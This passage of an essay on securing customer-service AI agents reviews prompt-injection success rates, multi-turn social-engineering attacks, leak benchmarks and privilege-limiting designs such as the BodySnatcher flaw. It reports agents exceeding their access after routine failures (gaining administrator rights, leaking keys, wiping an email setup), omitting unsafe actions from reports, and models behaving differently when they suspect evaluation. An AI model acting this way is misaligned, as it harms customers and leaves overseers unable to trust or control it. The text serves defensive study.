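Suppose for the moment that every attempt on Fiu had the same probability p of success, and that the attempts were independent. The probability that all 6,000 fail is then (1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6000) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%.

If p were above the bound, a run of 6,000 failures would have been less than 5% likely. The bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of failures, which gives 0.075% for the 4,000 emails in the first report.

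The bound is the highest success rate reasonably consistent with the experiment's results. The true rate may be much lower or even zero, but the bound is high enough to worry an operator. At 0.05% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 further attempts is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. In 10,000 further attempts, which a script can send to a shop's chat box in a few days, the chance is over 99%.

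### Real attempts are neither independent nor alike

Tests that report success rates for both one attempt and many provide a check on the assumption that attempts are independent. The table compares the measured rates for many attempts with those the formula predicts from the single-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
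| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The attacks were unusually strong, which is why the 4.7% success rate is so far above the 0.5% for the same model in the public competition. Attackers succeeded less often than the formula predicts in every row. For Opus 4.5, the gap grows from less than 5 percentage points at ten attempts to about 36 at a hundred.

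The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In an extreme case, an agent always fails in one scenario out of 20 and never fails in the rest. A single attempt then succeeds 5% of the time on average, but after a thousand attempts the attacker has still succeeded in only 5% of the scenarios. So the 39% and 99% calculated for Fiu are probably too high if the next attackers resemble the last ones, since many would repeat tricks that have already failed.

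A shop with one agent can't tell from an average over many scenarios whether its own agent is the one in 20 that always fails.

In other ways, the simple model understates the operator's risk. The 6,000 emails came from about 2,000 people, and 20 versions of one idea from the same person are far from 20 separate tests. If each person counts as a single trial, the upper bound rises from 0.05% to 0.15%, and the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 people succeeds could be as high as 78%.

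The bound also applies only to attackers like those who took part. Failed emails from curious programmers, however many, can't be used to estimate how often a professional would succeed with an automated search, a copy of the same model to practise on and a reason to persist. The success rate of attacks on Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96% entirely because of this kind of change in attacker.

Successes also tend to come in clusters, because an attack that works once often works again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who finds one working message can therefore use it repeatedly, or sell it, until the operator notices. The first success may take months, but the next hundred may take only an afternoon, as with the Instagram takeovers once the method had spread on Telegram.

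### Attacks that take several messages

Customers can talk to a support agent for as long as they like, but much of the evidence so far concerns single messages. In the 2026 competition, the attacker could not reply to the agent, and most people who wrote to Fiu did so only once.

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) created *GreyZone* to compare the automated services that companies use to attack their own agents. They assembled ten existing open-source agent applications, including a shop, a banking assistant and an email agent, and wrote 46 scenarios for studying longer attacks on them. So far they have published only two trial runs of one service, Promptfoo, so *GreyZone* does not yet provide an attack success rate.

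In one run, Promptfoo had ten messages to get a secret key out of a coding agent based on the model GLM-5.3-Flash. Posing as a colleague with a login problem, it asked for the key, then for parts of it, then for the agent to run tests that used it. The agent never disclosed the key, but it ran some of the tests and reported the results. Promptfoo used one result as a pretext for its next request.

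The other run ended in a leak after five messages. The attacker, an ordinary member of a group chat, wanted three figures from a confidential merger memo that only a second, private agent could read. The group's agent, based on GLM-4.7, refused at first because the memo was for management only. In the fourth message, the attacker claimed that the project lead had approved the request, and the agent accepted this without checking. In the fifth, the attacker told it to contact the private agent directly. The group's agent asked for the figures without mentioning who wanted them or that permission had been disputed, and the private agent handed over all three.

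The researchers would have recorded a refusal if they had stopped after the first message. Two runs can't show how common such reversals are, and neither GLM model is among the most resistant. Still, any dishonest customer might take the same steps with a human clerk. Zhou and colleagues are also careful about the coding agent, writing that a failed attack shows only that the service did not demonstrate a violation under those conditions, not that the agent is secure.

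### What a reliable measurement would need

Before relying on its agent's refusals, a business would need to test them against attackers who adapt. These attackers should know the defences, see how the agent responds, and have enough time and money to make a serious effort. They should include skilled people, who still find attacks that automated searches miss. Rerunning last year's prompt injections can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but a good score is weak evidence that the agent will resist new attacks.

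The attackers also need to hold conversations of realistic length with an agent that answers as it would in service. The same tests have to measure how well the agent serves honest customers, because an agent that ignores half its messages will score well on security. Testers should use the order and payment records to judge whether an attack succeeded, because an agent may claim to have issued a refund when it hasn't, or issue one without mentioning it.

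The test has to use the tools, data and safeguards that the shop deploys. Anthropic's safeguards cut the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.5%, and a shop that runs the same model in its own software may not have them. Gray Swan has announced a three-week public contest to attack production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds the model in real products. Reflection, one of the sponsors, calls it the most realistic challenge of its kind to date. The contest should narrow the gap between tests and practice, but it won't include the shop's refund tool.

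Tests are getting harder to disguise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models, released in November, more often voiced a suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, the measured rate of successful attacks would be too low. Mixing attacks into ordinary customer traffic would help, provided the testers work on a copy of the shop's systems.

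The more harm a successful attack could do, the more attempts testers need to run. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, they need about 300,000 independent attempts with no successes, which is more than the 2026 competition produced across all 13 models. Attempts are never fully independent, so the number needed in practice is higher.

Then the shop has to repeat the work whenever the model changes. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Opus 4.8 in May, Opus 5 in July and Opus 5.5 in September. Opus 5.5 was no worse than its predecessor at resisting injections, but it refused fewer malicious requests. A new tool or a rewritten prompt can matter as much as a new model.

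Few operators could afford such a programme, and no published study amounts to one. A shop can reasonably use the published rates to choose a more resistant model, which will reduce the number of successful attacks. But the rates don't justify relying on the model's refusals alone to protect the customer table. Some designers have turned to architectures that remain safe when the model fails to refuse.

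## What agents disclose or do without an attacker

An agent can give away private data or go beyond its task even if it refuses every malicious request. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, warns that a model can leak private data "without an attacker behind it", for example by sending a connected tool more data than the user expected. It adds that an agent may misunderstand a request and offer a refund it shouldn't, or delete information it should have kept.

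In *When your AI agent publishes internal data*, Olejnik describes a leak on ClawdINT, his website where AI agents research current events and publish assessments. One agent apparently also had access to a cyber-security firm's internal platform, which held analysis of current threats. The agent found relevant material there and published a well-structured assessment that correctly named the source. Someone from the firm asked Olejnik to remove the assessment, and he did. He thinks the agent did its job but had broader access than anyone had intended. He doesn't name the firm and is the only source for the story, but researchers have since produced similar leaks in tests.

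### Why it happens

When an agent merges material from several sources into one text for the model, each document's access rights stay in the original system unless developers carry them over. Olejnik's agent credited the right source, but nothing connected that source with a list of people allowed to read it.

Even with such a list, it can be hard to judge who may see what. Many privacy researchers use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, in which the same disclosure can be right or wrong depending on whose data it is, what kind it is, who sends it, who receives it and on what terms. *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) treats sharing as appropriate only if the situation calls for the information and the recipient's role entitles them to it. For example, a courier needs a customer's address to deliver her parcel, but if he asks the shop's support agent a month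 later where she lives, the agent should refuse, because the situation no longer calls for it.

Agents also tend to treat having access as permission to use it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives two everyday examples: phoning the airport when nobody asked for a call, and reading someone's bank activity to help budget for a trip. Both could seem helpful. *SNARE* (2026) describes a test in which the programming agent Claude Code read the database files it needed, then opened a file outside its task and copied the live database's connection details into its work. It finished the task, so checking only the result might have missed the problem.

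*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) reports about 7,500 runs of four programming agents on 500 harmless scenarios. Claude Code never went beyond what it was allowed to touch when the prompt spelled out those limits, but it did in 17.1% of the same scenarios when the researchers removed that statement. A shop can write its main boundaries into a prompt, but it can hardly list every boundary that a sensible employee would take for granted.

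### Tests of confidentiality

*CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce study, tested agents on the customer databases of two invented companies. The tests included requests for other customers' details, internal figures and company secrets such as unpublished pricing strategies, with 80 requests of each kind for each company. Agents were supposed to refuse all of them. For the company that sold to other businesses, nine models each refused between 0% and 2.1% of these requests when each request came as a single message. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 0.4%, or about one in 240. The requests needed no trick, and a customer might have made them out of curiosity.

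The researchers then told the agents to decline requests for sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate rose to 24.2%, but its success rate on ordinary customer questions fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. The instruction worked less well in longer conversations. These models are long outdated, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The results still show that a model can be competent at customer service without tending to keep information confidential.

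An agent can also leak information when the request is innocent. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) wrote 125 office scenarios in which an employee asks an agent to gather information and send it to someone. The agent's tools return four facts that the recipient needs and four that the recipient must not see. The nine models tested disclosed at least one forbidden fact in 15.8% to 50.9% of scenarios, and GPT-5 did so in 27.8%.

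The models were usually more careful with recipients outside the company, but GPT-5 still disclosed something to them in 16.7% of scenarios and Grok-3 in 45.8%. One leak revealed a negotiator's walk-away price, the figure the shop would most want to keep from its wholesale buyers.

DeepSeek-R1 leaked least often but passed on only 53% of the facts that recipients needed. Models that gave more useful answers tended to leak more, although GPT-4.1 gave outside recipients 99% of what they needed and leaked in only 8.3% of those scenarios. The exact rates call for some caution because a language model generated most of the material, simulated the tools and judged the answers, and because GPT-5 dates from August 2025.

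Agents can also disclose too much to their own tools. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that agents passed on profile details the task didn't require in 20 of 30 sessions (66.7%) when no visible rule forbade it. Adding a rule lowered the rate to 60.0% with the mildest wording and 26.7% with the strictest. If the shop's agent books couriers through an outside service, it could give that service a customer's date of birth.

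### Tests of rule-following

The best-known tests of service agents belong to the τ-bench family, which began in 2024. The agent receives a written policy and tools, and a language model plays the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that in the second version, τ²-bench, some tasks require the agent to refuse and others require it to make the correct change. The agent passes only if the database's final state and what it told the customer are both right.

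The overall score does not show how often an agent broke a rule along the way. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) measured this on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks in τ³-bench. GLM-4.7-Flash broke at least one rule in 123 of 164 runs (75%), and Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 151 of 163 (93%). Both are small open models. The rules include guidelines on how to communicate with customers, so many of these violations may have been trivial.

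Newer and larger models do better. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 26 airline tasks, running each task five times. It checked for unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, missing identity checks and failures to resist customers who tried to get round the policy. The most recent models broke far fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common failure in every model, which is a risk for a shop that wants to give an agent its refund tool.

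An agent could also succeed at a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. A support agent that handles a case correctly in testing may therefore get it wrong with a customer. The test is also too small to show that severe errors are rare enough. By the same calculation as for the emails to Fiu, a model with no severe errors in all 130 runs could still make them in 2.3% of conversations. Those runs also repeat only 26 tasks, so they are weaker evidence than runs of 130 different tasks.

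### When an ordinary step fails

Most of these tests give the agent working tools. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, instead gave agents simple jobs and made something go wrong, such as a missing file, a dead web page or a refused permission. Nobody tried to mislead the agents. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (64.9%), they responded with at least one unsafe action of medium or high severity, such as searching through unrelated files, weakening security settings or writing to strangers. They left about half of the unsafe actions out of their final reports. The same assessment of 406 successful runs without a fault found only one action of medium severity and none of high severity.

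In one run, an agent lacked permission to read a file. It searched the computer, found it could get administrator rights, and used them to print all the system's settings. The output contained the secret from the file along with the researchers' own OpenAI key, and the agent gave the secret to the user.

Many of these agents could run any command on their machine, which a support agent normally can't, so the 64.9% rate doesn't apply to the shop. But failed lookups are routine in customer service. If a customer mistypes her order number, an agent with a broad search tool may search for her surname instead and show her the order of someone with the same surname.

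Similar failures have occurred in real companies. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) relays an account from NordLayer, a security vendor, of a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, read all the computer's environment variables instead and exposed working passwords. In a larger case, coding agents needed to show reviewers screenshots of their work, but their command-line tools could not attach images to private projects on GitHub. The agents put the pictures in public projects and linked to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*. The security firm Glow found more than 13,000 such images, some with client information and financial data.

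During 2026, several AI developers also disclosed that agents they were testing had entered other organisations' systems. The Hacker News' *CERT-In Warns AI Agents Accessed Sensitive Data at Indian Organizations During Testing* (2026) reports that some of these agents used exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions to read business records, and that none of the Indian organisations noticed. According to The National, OpenAI's research agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. These cases show that an agent may use any access that works, even if nobody meant it to have that access. They apply only partly to support agents, because the agents under test could move freely around the internet and work for long periods, whereas a shop's agent has a few fixed tools and short conversations.

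### Agents that deal with people other than their owners

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in a position closer to that of a public-facing agent. Twenty AI researchers interacted for two weeks with six personal assistants that had email, chat and their own computers. Most of the reported cases involve requests from people other than the assistant's owner. The researchers were trying to break the agents, so this was not ordinary use, and the study does not estimate how often agents fail.

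Many of the failures required little or no deception. People who did not own the agents asked them to list files, run commands and transfer data, and the agents usually complied unless the request looked suspicious. One researcher, claiming to be short of time, got a list of 124 emails and then the text of nine that had nothing to do with him. Another agent refused to reveal a social security number contained in an email, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it sent everything, including the number, a bank account and medical details. It had reacted to how sensitive the request sounded and overlooked the contents of its reply.

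In one case, a researcher asked an assistant to arrange a meeting with its owner, and the assistant disclosed the owner's private email address while declining. It ran on Claude Opus 4.6, the same model as Fiu, which kept its secret through 6,000 emails. Fiu's instructions specified exactly what to protect, but presumably nobody had told this assistant that the address was private.

A researcher who had emailed another assistant a secret wanted the message deleted, but the assistant had no tool for deleting email. With her approval but not its owner's, it wiped its whole email set-up, which was much more than the situation required. It reported that the secret was gone, but the message was still in the mailbox on the provider's server. The owner had to reinstall the software.

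### What accidents add to the exposure rule

The argument for the exposure rule relies on the claim that text can get an agent to use any capability it has. The evidence on accidents supports the weaker claim that an agent will sometimes use a capability for someone who has no right to the result. That is enough to show that giving the shop's agent the whole customer table would be unsafe even if the agent resisted every prompt injection.

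Accidents are a weaker reason than attacks for restricting access. An attacker looks for the most valuable thing within reach, while an accident usually involves something close to the task. A faulty order lookup might expose another customer's order, but it is unlikely to expose the payroll. Honest customers also don't try to get around instructions, so a clear prompt prevents many accidents, though it would not stop someone trying to cause the same harm.

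But an accident can happen in any conversation, and people outside the company see a public-facing agent's mistakes. When an internal assistant shows an employee the wrong record, the company can at least tell him to delete it, but the shop has no such authority over a customer.

The controls that the direct-call reading requires, such as a lookup limited to the logged-in customer's orders, also prevent many accidents. They help less when the requester is entitled to see the data but the agent sends it somewhere else, which is probably what happened in Olejnik's case. They must also cover every route to the same result. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tests whether persistent agents break workplace rules. Tools blocked some forbidden steps, but the agents found other ways to break the rules, and one released 14 orders through an emergency option.

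### How rare would accidents have to be?

Cyera, a data security company, counts 188 cases of damage by AI agents with no attacker involved in Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*. A count of this kind can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. Whether a given rate is negligible depends on the number of conversations and the harm done by each error. If the shop has N conversations a year, each error costs L on average and the shop can tolerate a yearly loss of H, the highest acceptable error rate is

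q = H / (N × L).

Suppose the shop has 1,000 conversations a day. If one in 1,000 ends in a wrong refund of $20, the shop loses $7,300 a year, which it may accept as the price of a cheaper service. The same error rate would be intolerable if each error gave a customer's home address to a stranger.

| Share of conversations with a disclosure | Expected disclosures a year | Error-free conversations needed to show the rate is no higher |
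|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,650 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 365 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 4 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 365,000 | 1 | about 1.1 million |

The last column uses 95% confidence and assumes independent conversations. For private addresses, the concern could reasonably be called negligible at one disclosure a year, which for this shop means about one error in 365,000 conversations. A bank with a hundred times the traffic would need an error rate a hundred times lower. Rabanser and colleagues cite a standard for safety-critical equipment that requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below one in 100,000. If that limit were applied to each conversation, it would still allow the shop three or four disclosures a year.

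No published test includes nearly enough conversations, but a shop can measure accidents in ordinary service, which it can't do for attacks that nobody has invented yet. As in tests of attacks, it has to rely on its own records rather than the agent's reports. It should also measure how often its human clerks make the same mistakes, because an agent that leaks less than they do would be an improvement even if it missed the target.

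The rates in *CI-Work* are far higher than one in 365,000, but every scenario in that test gives the agent information it should not disclose. In a real shop, the disclosure rate per conversation is the share of conversations in which the model receives someone else's data, multiplied by the share of those in which it discloses the data. If the model receives such data in one conversation in 1,000 and discloses it in a tenth of those, the shop can expect about 37 disclosures a year. To get down to one a year, the shop could look for a model that discloses the data in fewer than 0.3% of the conversations where it receives it, or change the lookup tool so that other customers' data almost never reaches the model.

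## Limiting the agent to the rights of the person it is serving

A shop can keep other customers' data away from the model by giving its support agent only the rights of the customer in the conversation. The agent then can't disclose a stranger's address, whether by mistake or because someone tricked it, because it can't look it up.

### The rule and its two versions

In his article on prompt injection, David C of the NCSC endorses the rule that when a model processes information from a party, "the privileges it has drops to that of the party". Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at the rule in an exchange on X. David C calls it "attractively simple" and applies it to email. Nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so a model that processes outsiders' emails shouldn't have that access either.

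The rule removes the condition that makes a confused deputy possible, which *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) states formally. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (s, t) is in R if s may access t. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for which

(user, target) ∉ R but (agent, target) ∈ R.

Suppose an employee asks an agent for everyone's salary. He has no right to open the personnel database, but the agent does, because it needs the database for administrative work. If the agent's rights never exceed the user's, it cannot reach anything that he can't, even if the model fails to notice that the request is improper.

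The blogger Ayende reaches a similar position in *AI Agents Security* by treating the agent as the user. In his view, an agent is an outsider to a company's systems even if the company built it. He compares it to a defence lawyer visiting a client in prison. Prison staff let the lawyer in and cooperate up to a point, but they do not assume he is on their side.

Ayende's example is also an online shop. The agent can read the current customer's invoices and the product catalogue, and it can search them in ways the website doesn't offer. It can see whether a product is in stock, but not how many the shop has. To change anything, it has to use an interface that applies the shop's business rules. If a customer talks the agent into requesting his neighbour's orders, he should get no more access than he would by editing the customer number in a web address.

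The two versions differ over whose rights limit the agent. Ayende means the person the agent is serving, while the rule David C quotes covers any party whose text the model processes, including the author of a product review. The versions have the same effect if the agent reads only one customer's messages and the shop's own data.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats the user's rights as the maximum an agent should have, and recommends reducing its access further wherever possible. A customer may close her own account, but an agent that only tracks parcels doesn't need that right.

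### How the shop could apply it

The shop's tools currently share one account that can read the whole customer table. To apply the rule, the shop must first identify the requester without involving the model. The customer logs in on the website, which passes her customer number to the software that runs the agent. If she then writes that she is someone else, the model may treat her as that person, but the software still has the customer number from her login.

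Another service issues a credential for the conversation. It names the customer, lists the permitted actions, such as reading orders and requesting returns, and expires after perhaps 15 minutes. The service signs the credential so the shop's other systems can detect changes to it. The agent's software attaches the credential to every tool call, and the model never sees it. The shop also has to remove the old account's access to the customer table, or a faulty tool could still use that access.

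*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) sets goals for such credentials, assuming that an attacker controls everything the model outputs. A stolen credential should be useless outside the software that received it, and the operator should be able to revoke it promptly. The thieves who took Drift's tokens could export whole customer databases for days, whereas a thief with the shop's credential could read one customer's orders for a few minutes at most.

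If the agent passes work to another agent, it must pass on the limits too. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how these can get lost. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without the restriction that its own task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because it has no way to detect that a stranger's email caused the request. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes that each handover may narrow the permissions but never widen them. Under that rule, the finance agent would have received read-only access, and the payment would have failed.

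When a tool requests an order, the database filters the records by the customer number in the credential. A request for order 5012 returns the order only if it belongs to this customer. If it belongs to someone else, the agent gets the same answer as for an order that doesn't exist. Many databases can apply such a filter to every query automatically. A flaw in one tool, like the SQL injection in Unit 42's test assistant, would then expose only the customer's own records, unless the attacker could also change the customer number that the filter uses.

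For sensitive changes, such as a new email or delivery address, the shop should require fresh proof of identity, because the login may be hours old and someone else may be using the customer's phone. The customer could enter a password or a code from an authenticator app on a page that shows the exact change. Ordinary software, rather than the agent, should generate that page. If she typed the code into the chat, a manipulated agent could use it to approve a different change. A code sent by email must go to the address already on file, a check that Meta's recovery system missed.

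With these controls in place, the following requests have the same result whatever the model outputs.

| What the model requests | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbour's order | No such order | The database filters by customer |
| The whole customer table | The requester's own row | The database filters by customer |
| An email to an address of the model's choosing | Refused | Customers have no right to send email in the shop's name |
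| A refund for a parcel that nobody returned | Refused | The payment service decides what the shop owes |
| A new delivery address | On hold | The requester has to prove his identity again |
| Cancellation of the requester's own order | Carried out | The requester has this right, even if he didn't ask for the cancellation |

These controls matter most to operators who use cheaper models. Mellafe Zuvic reports tests of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as necessary for the user's task. The cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials on average, compared with 18.9% for the leading models. In the shop, attempts to exceed the customer's rights would fail with either kind of model.

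### Visitors who have not proved who they are

An anonymous visitor has only the rights of the general public, so an agent serving one can read the catalogue and the published help pages but no orders. The public-only reading of the exposure rule would allow the same access. Some anonymous visitors are customers who bought something without opening an account. For them, the shop could send a code to the email address on the order and then issue a credential for that order alone.

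This rule leaves account recovery as hard as it was for Meta, because the shop must still decide how much proof of identity is enough. Until a locked-out customer provides that proof, the agent can explain the recovery process and start it, but has only the rights of a stranger.

### Actions a customer may request but not approve

A customer has the right to request a refund but not to grant himself one. An agent with his rights can file a claim, which the payment service then checks against the shop's records. Ayende likewise writes that when a customer under 18 tries to buy alcohol, the function that adds items to the basket, not the language model, should stop the purchase.

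Such checks are only as reliable as the information they use. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the rules come from a model's output at any stage, including drafting. If a shop let a model compile its list of approved payees from old emails, for example, an attacker could get onto the list by sending an email.

Mellafe Zuvic also tested the payment control ScopeGate against an adaptive attacker, another language model that was told the reason for every refusal. Over 40 rounds, ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised requests, and most of the other rounds produced malformed requests. The test was small and, like the earlier ones, Mellafe Zuvic's own.

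The rule becomes restrictive when the shop wants the agent to use discretion. A clerk who waives the delivery fee for someone who has waited three weeks is using the shop's authority, since customers can't waive their own fees. The shop could turn some of these decisions into fixed rules, such as waiving the fee automatically on any parcel more than two weeks late, and leave the rest to staff. If it lets the agent decide, even for small amounts, it has given the agent more than the customer's rights.

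### Knowledge shared by all customers

Filtering by customer works only for records that belong to a customer. If the shop trains its model further on old support conversations, the model may reproduce details from them without looking anything up, so the database can't filter those details out.

Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, argue that a person should be allowed to use such a model only if he may read every document that went into its additional training. If U is the set of people who will use the model, and A(d) is the set of people who may read document d, the permitted training documents are

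{d : U ⊆ A(d)}.

The more people use the model, the fewer documents qualify. Twenty colleagues in one department may have access to many of the same documents, but anyone can use a public-facing agent, so only public documents qualify. The shop could remove names and addresses from the old conversations first, but Bhatt and colleagues point out that this reduces leaks and doesn't guarantee that none occur. They work for Microsoft, which sells a tuning service based on their principle, but their reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

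Notes that the agent keeps between conversations raise the same problem, which the shop can avoid by keeping separate notes for each customer. Other information, such as stock levels, belongs to the shop, which has to decide what any customer may know. Ayende, for example, lets the agent see whether a product is in stock but not how many there are.

### When a user's own rights work against him

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that books appointments and uses a calendar to find free times. A dishonest user might ask it to reserve a table and also to tell him whether his friend John has any bookings that week. If the assistant has only the user's access to the calendar, it can't see John's bookings.

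But other people can create events in the user's calendar, and one of them could hide instructions in small white type in an event's description. The instructions might tell the assistant to return a malicious link that sends details of the user's other events to the attacker. The assistant can read those events because the user can. Similarly, a hotel could plant text in its description that tells the assistant to book an expensive suite when the user asked for a simple room. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that limiting the assistant to the user's rights leaves it vulnerable to such text.

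If an email assistant has the same access as its user, the user has nothing to gain by attacking it, but an outsider who can send him email has a great deal to gain. Limiting the agent to the user's rights therefore removes most of the motive for direct injection by the user, but not for indirect injection through content such as email.

Ayende answers a similar objection from a reader by separating risks to the user from risks to the system. If a fraudster persuades a grandmother to buy gift cards, she loses money but the bank is safe, but a fraudster who could persuade the bank's teller would threaten everyone. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't help a customer whose order disappeared because of a planted review, and another reader adds that the shop could be legally liable. The distinction also fails when the user is an employee with broad access, as the ServiceNow administrator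 was when a planted support ticket steered his agents.

Applying the rule to everyone whose text the model has read would prevent these attacks. If parties p₁ to pₙ have contributed text, the agent has only the rights they all share:

rights(agent) = rights(p₁) ∩ … ∩ rights(pₙ).

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart home where limiting the agent's rights would help. The owner and a guest share an agent, and the guest may leave messages but not open the front door. The guest leaves a message telling the agent to open the door, and the owner later asks the agent to read his messages. The agent can open the door if it has all the owner's rights, but not if it has only the rights that the owner and guest share.

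The same restriction, however, would make the calendar assistant almost useless. Once it had read a stranger's invitation, it could no longer check the owner's other appointments to see whether he was free. In the shop, reading one product review would reduce the agent to public access, so it could not then look up the customer's order.

Bhatt and colleagues accept such a restriction on the documents an assistant can read. When it drafts Alice's reply to an email from Bob, they would let it use only documents that both may read. Otherwise Bob could hide instructions in his email and receive secrets encoded in an ordinary-looking reply. They report that this can work even if people review both messages. The drawback is that Alice may want to tell Bob something he could not have looked up himself. She would have to give him access to the document or write that part of the reply herself.

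Less drastic designs control what the agent reads. The booking assistant could see when the user is busy but not event descriptions. The shop could have a separate agent read the reviews and return only a list of product numbers. Ji and colleagues instead track which sources have influenced the agent and apply fixed rules to its tool calls. No attack succeeded in the benchmarks they used, and the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one. The result depends on correct labels for every tool and data source, which are harder to get in a company's systems than in a benchmark.

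### BodySnatcher

An operator can apply the rule only if it knows whom the agent is serving. In October 2025, AppOmni's Aaron Costello found a flaw in how ServiceNow's AI platform established who that was, and AppOmni named the flaw BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow lets companies connect its chatbot to outside programs such as Slack, so that employees can get help without logging in to ServiceNow. The outside program identifies itself with a secret. ServiceNow can then match the employee to their ServiceNow account, so that the chatbot acts with that employee's rights.

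ServiceNow had given every customer the same secret for connections intended for AI agents, and it accepted an email address as proof of who was writing. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could pose as that administrator without a password or second factor. AppOmni considers the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, because the attacker could do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. But the same connection could start AI agents, and ServiceNow had supplied every customer with an agent that could create almost any kind of record. In AppOmni's demonstration, that agent created an account and made it an administrator.

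The agent asked for confirmation before each change, but it asked in the same conversation, and the impostor could approve the change without seeing the question. AppOmni recommends requiring a second factor when an outside user is linked to an account, and says this would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage.

In its entry in MITRE's public register of software flaws, *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), ServiceNow says that someone without a login could impersonate another user and do whatever that user "is entitled to perform". TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* quotes the company's advisory, which says ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, a week after AppOmni's report. ServiceNow also replaced the secret and removed the powerful agent. CISA's January 2026 note in the register lists no known exploitation.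 AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. AppOmni has an interest in making that claim because it sells protection for ServiceNow, but ServiceNow itself scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

The agent in the demonstration had the rights of the user it appeared to be serving, just as the rule requires. When the identity check works, an attacker has only his own rights. When it fails, he can choose whose rights to use, so what he can reach is

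⋃ rights(p), taken over every person p he can impersonate.

A shop can reduce this set by preventing staff accounts from being linked to the customer chat. A failed check could still expose one customer after another, as it did at Meta, but it would not give the attacker an administrator's tools.

*Delegation Without Trust* assumes that the operator's systems can correctly identify the software that calls them, and describes this assumption as "load-bearing". Its protection against stolen credentials is only as strong as that identification.

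ServiceNow's ordinary access controls have also failed since then. ThaiCERT's *ServiceNow Releases Security Update After Vulnerability Used to Access Customer Instances* (2026) reports that an intruder used another flaw to get into some customers' systems before ServiceNow fixed it in June. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026) records a further access-control flaw in August, with no known exploitation. Software checks are far more predictable than a model's refusals, but they still need testing.

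### Would it be enough?

Limiting the agent to the customer's rights meets the direct-call reading of the exposure rule only if the database itself checks the customer's credential. If the agent's own software does the filtering instead, a thief with a service account's credential could bypass it. The direct-call reading also covers information that belongs to no customer, such as the shop's lowest acceptable price, which filtering by customer can't protect.

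*DelegateGuard* separates what the model proposes from what the software carries out, and testers should do the same when checking whether the controls hold. If a model proposes 10,000 requests for other customers' orders and the database fulfils none, that is strong evidence that the filter works, but if the model proposes none, the filter hasn't been tested. To avoid this problem, testers can send the forbidden requests themselves, without the model, using an ordinary customer's credential. The result still applies if the shop changes its model, but not if it changes its tools or database.

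Those tests don't check whether the credential belongs to the right person. To test the identity check, the shop could compare how often impostors get into accounts through the agent and through the website. It could also count the changes customers say they never asked for, and compare agents that read reviews and other outside text with agents that don't.

Limiting a support agent to the customer's rights would be sufficient if, after several years of real attacks, agents limited this way had disclosed no other customers' records and had caused no more account takeovers or disputed changes than the same shops' websites. If disputed changes were common only among agents that read outside text, operators would also have to restrict what the agent reads.

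## Limiting which kinds of access may be combined

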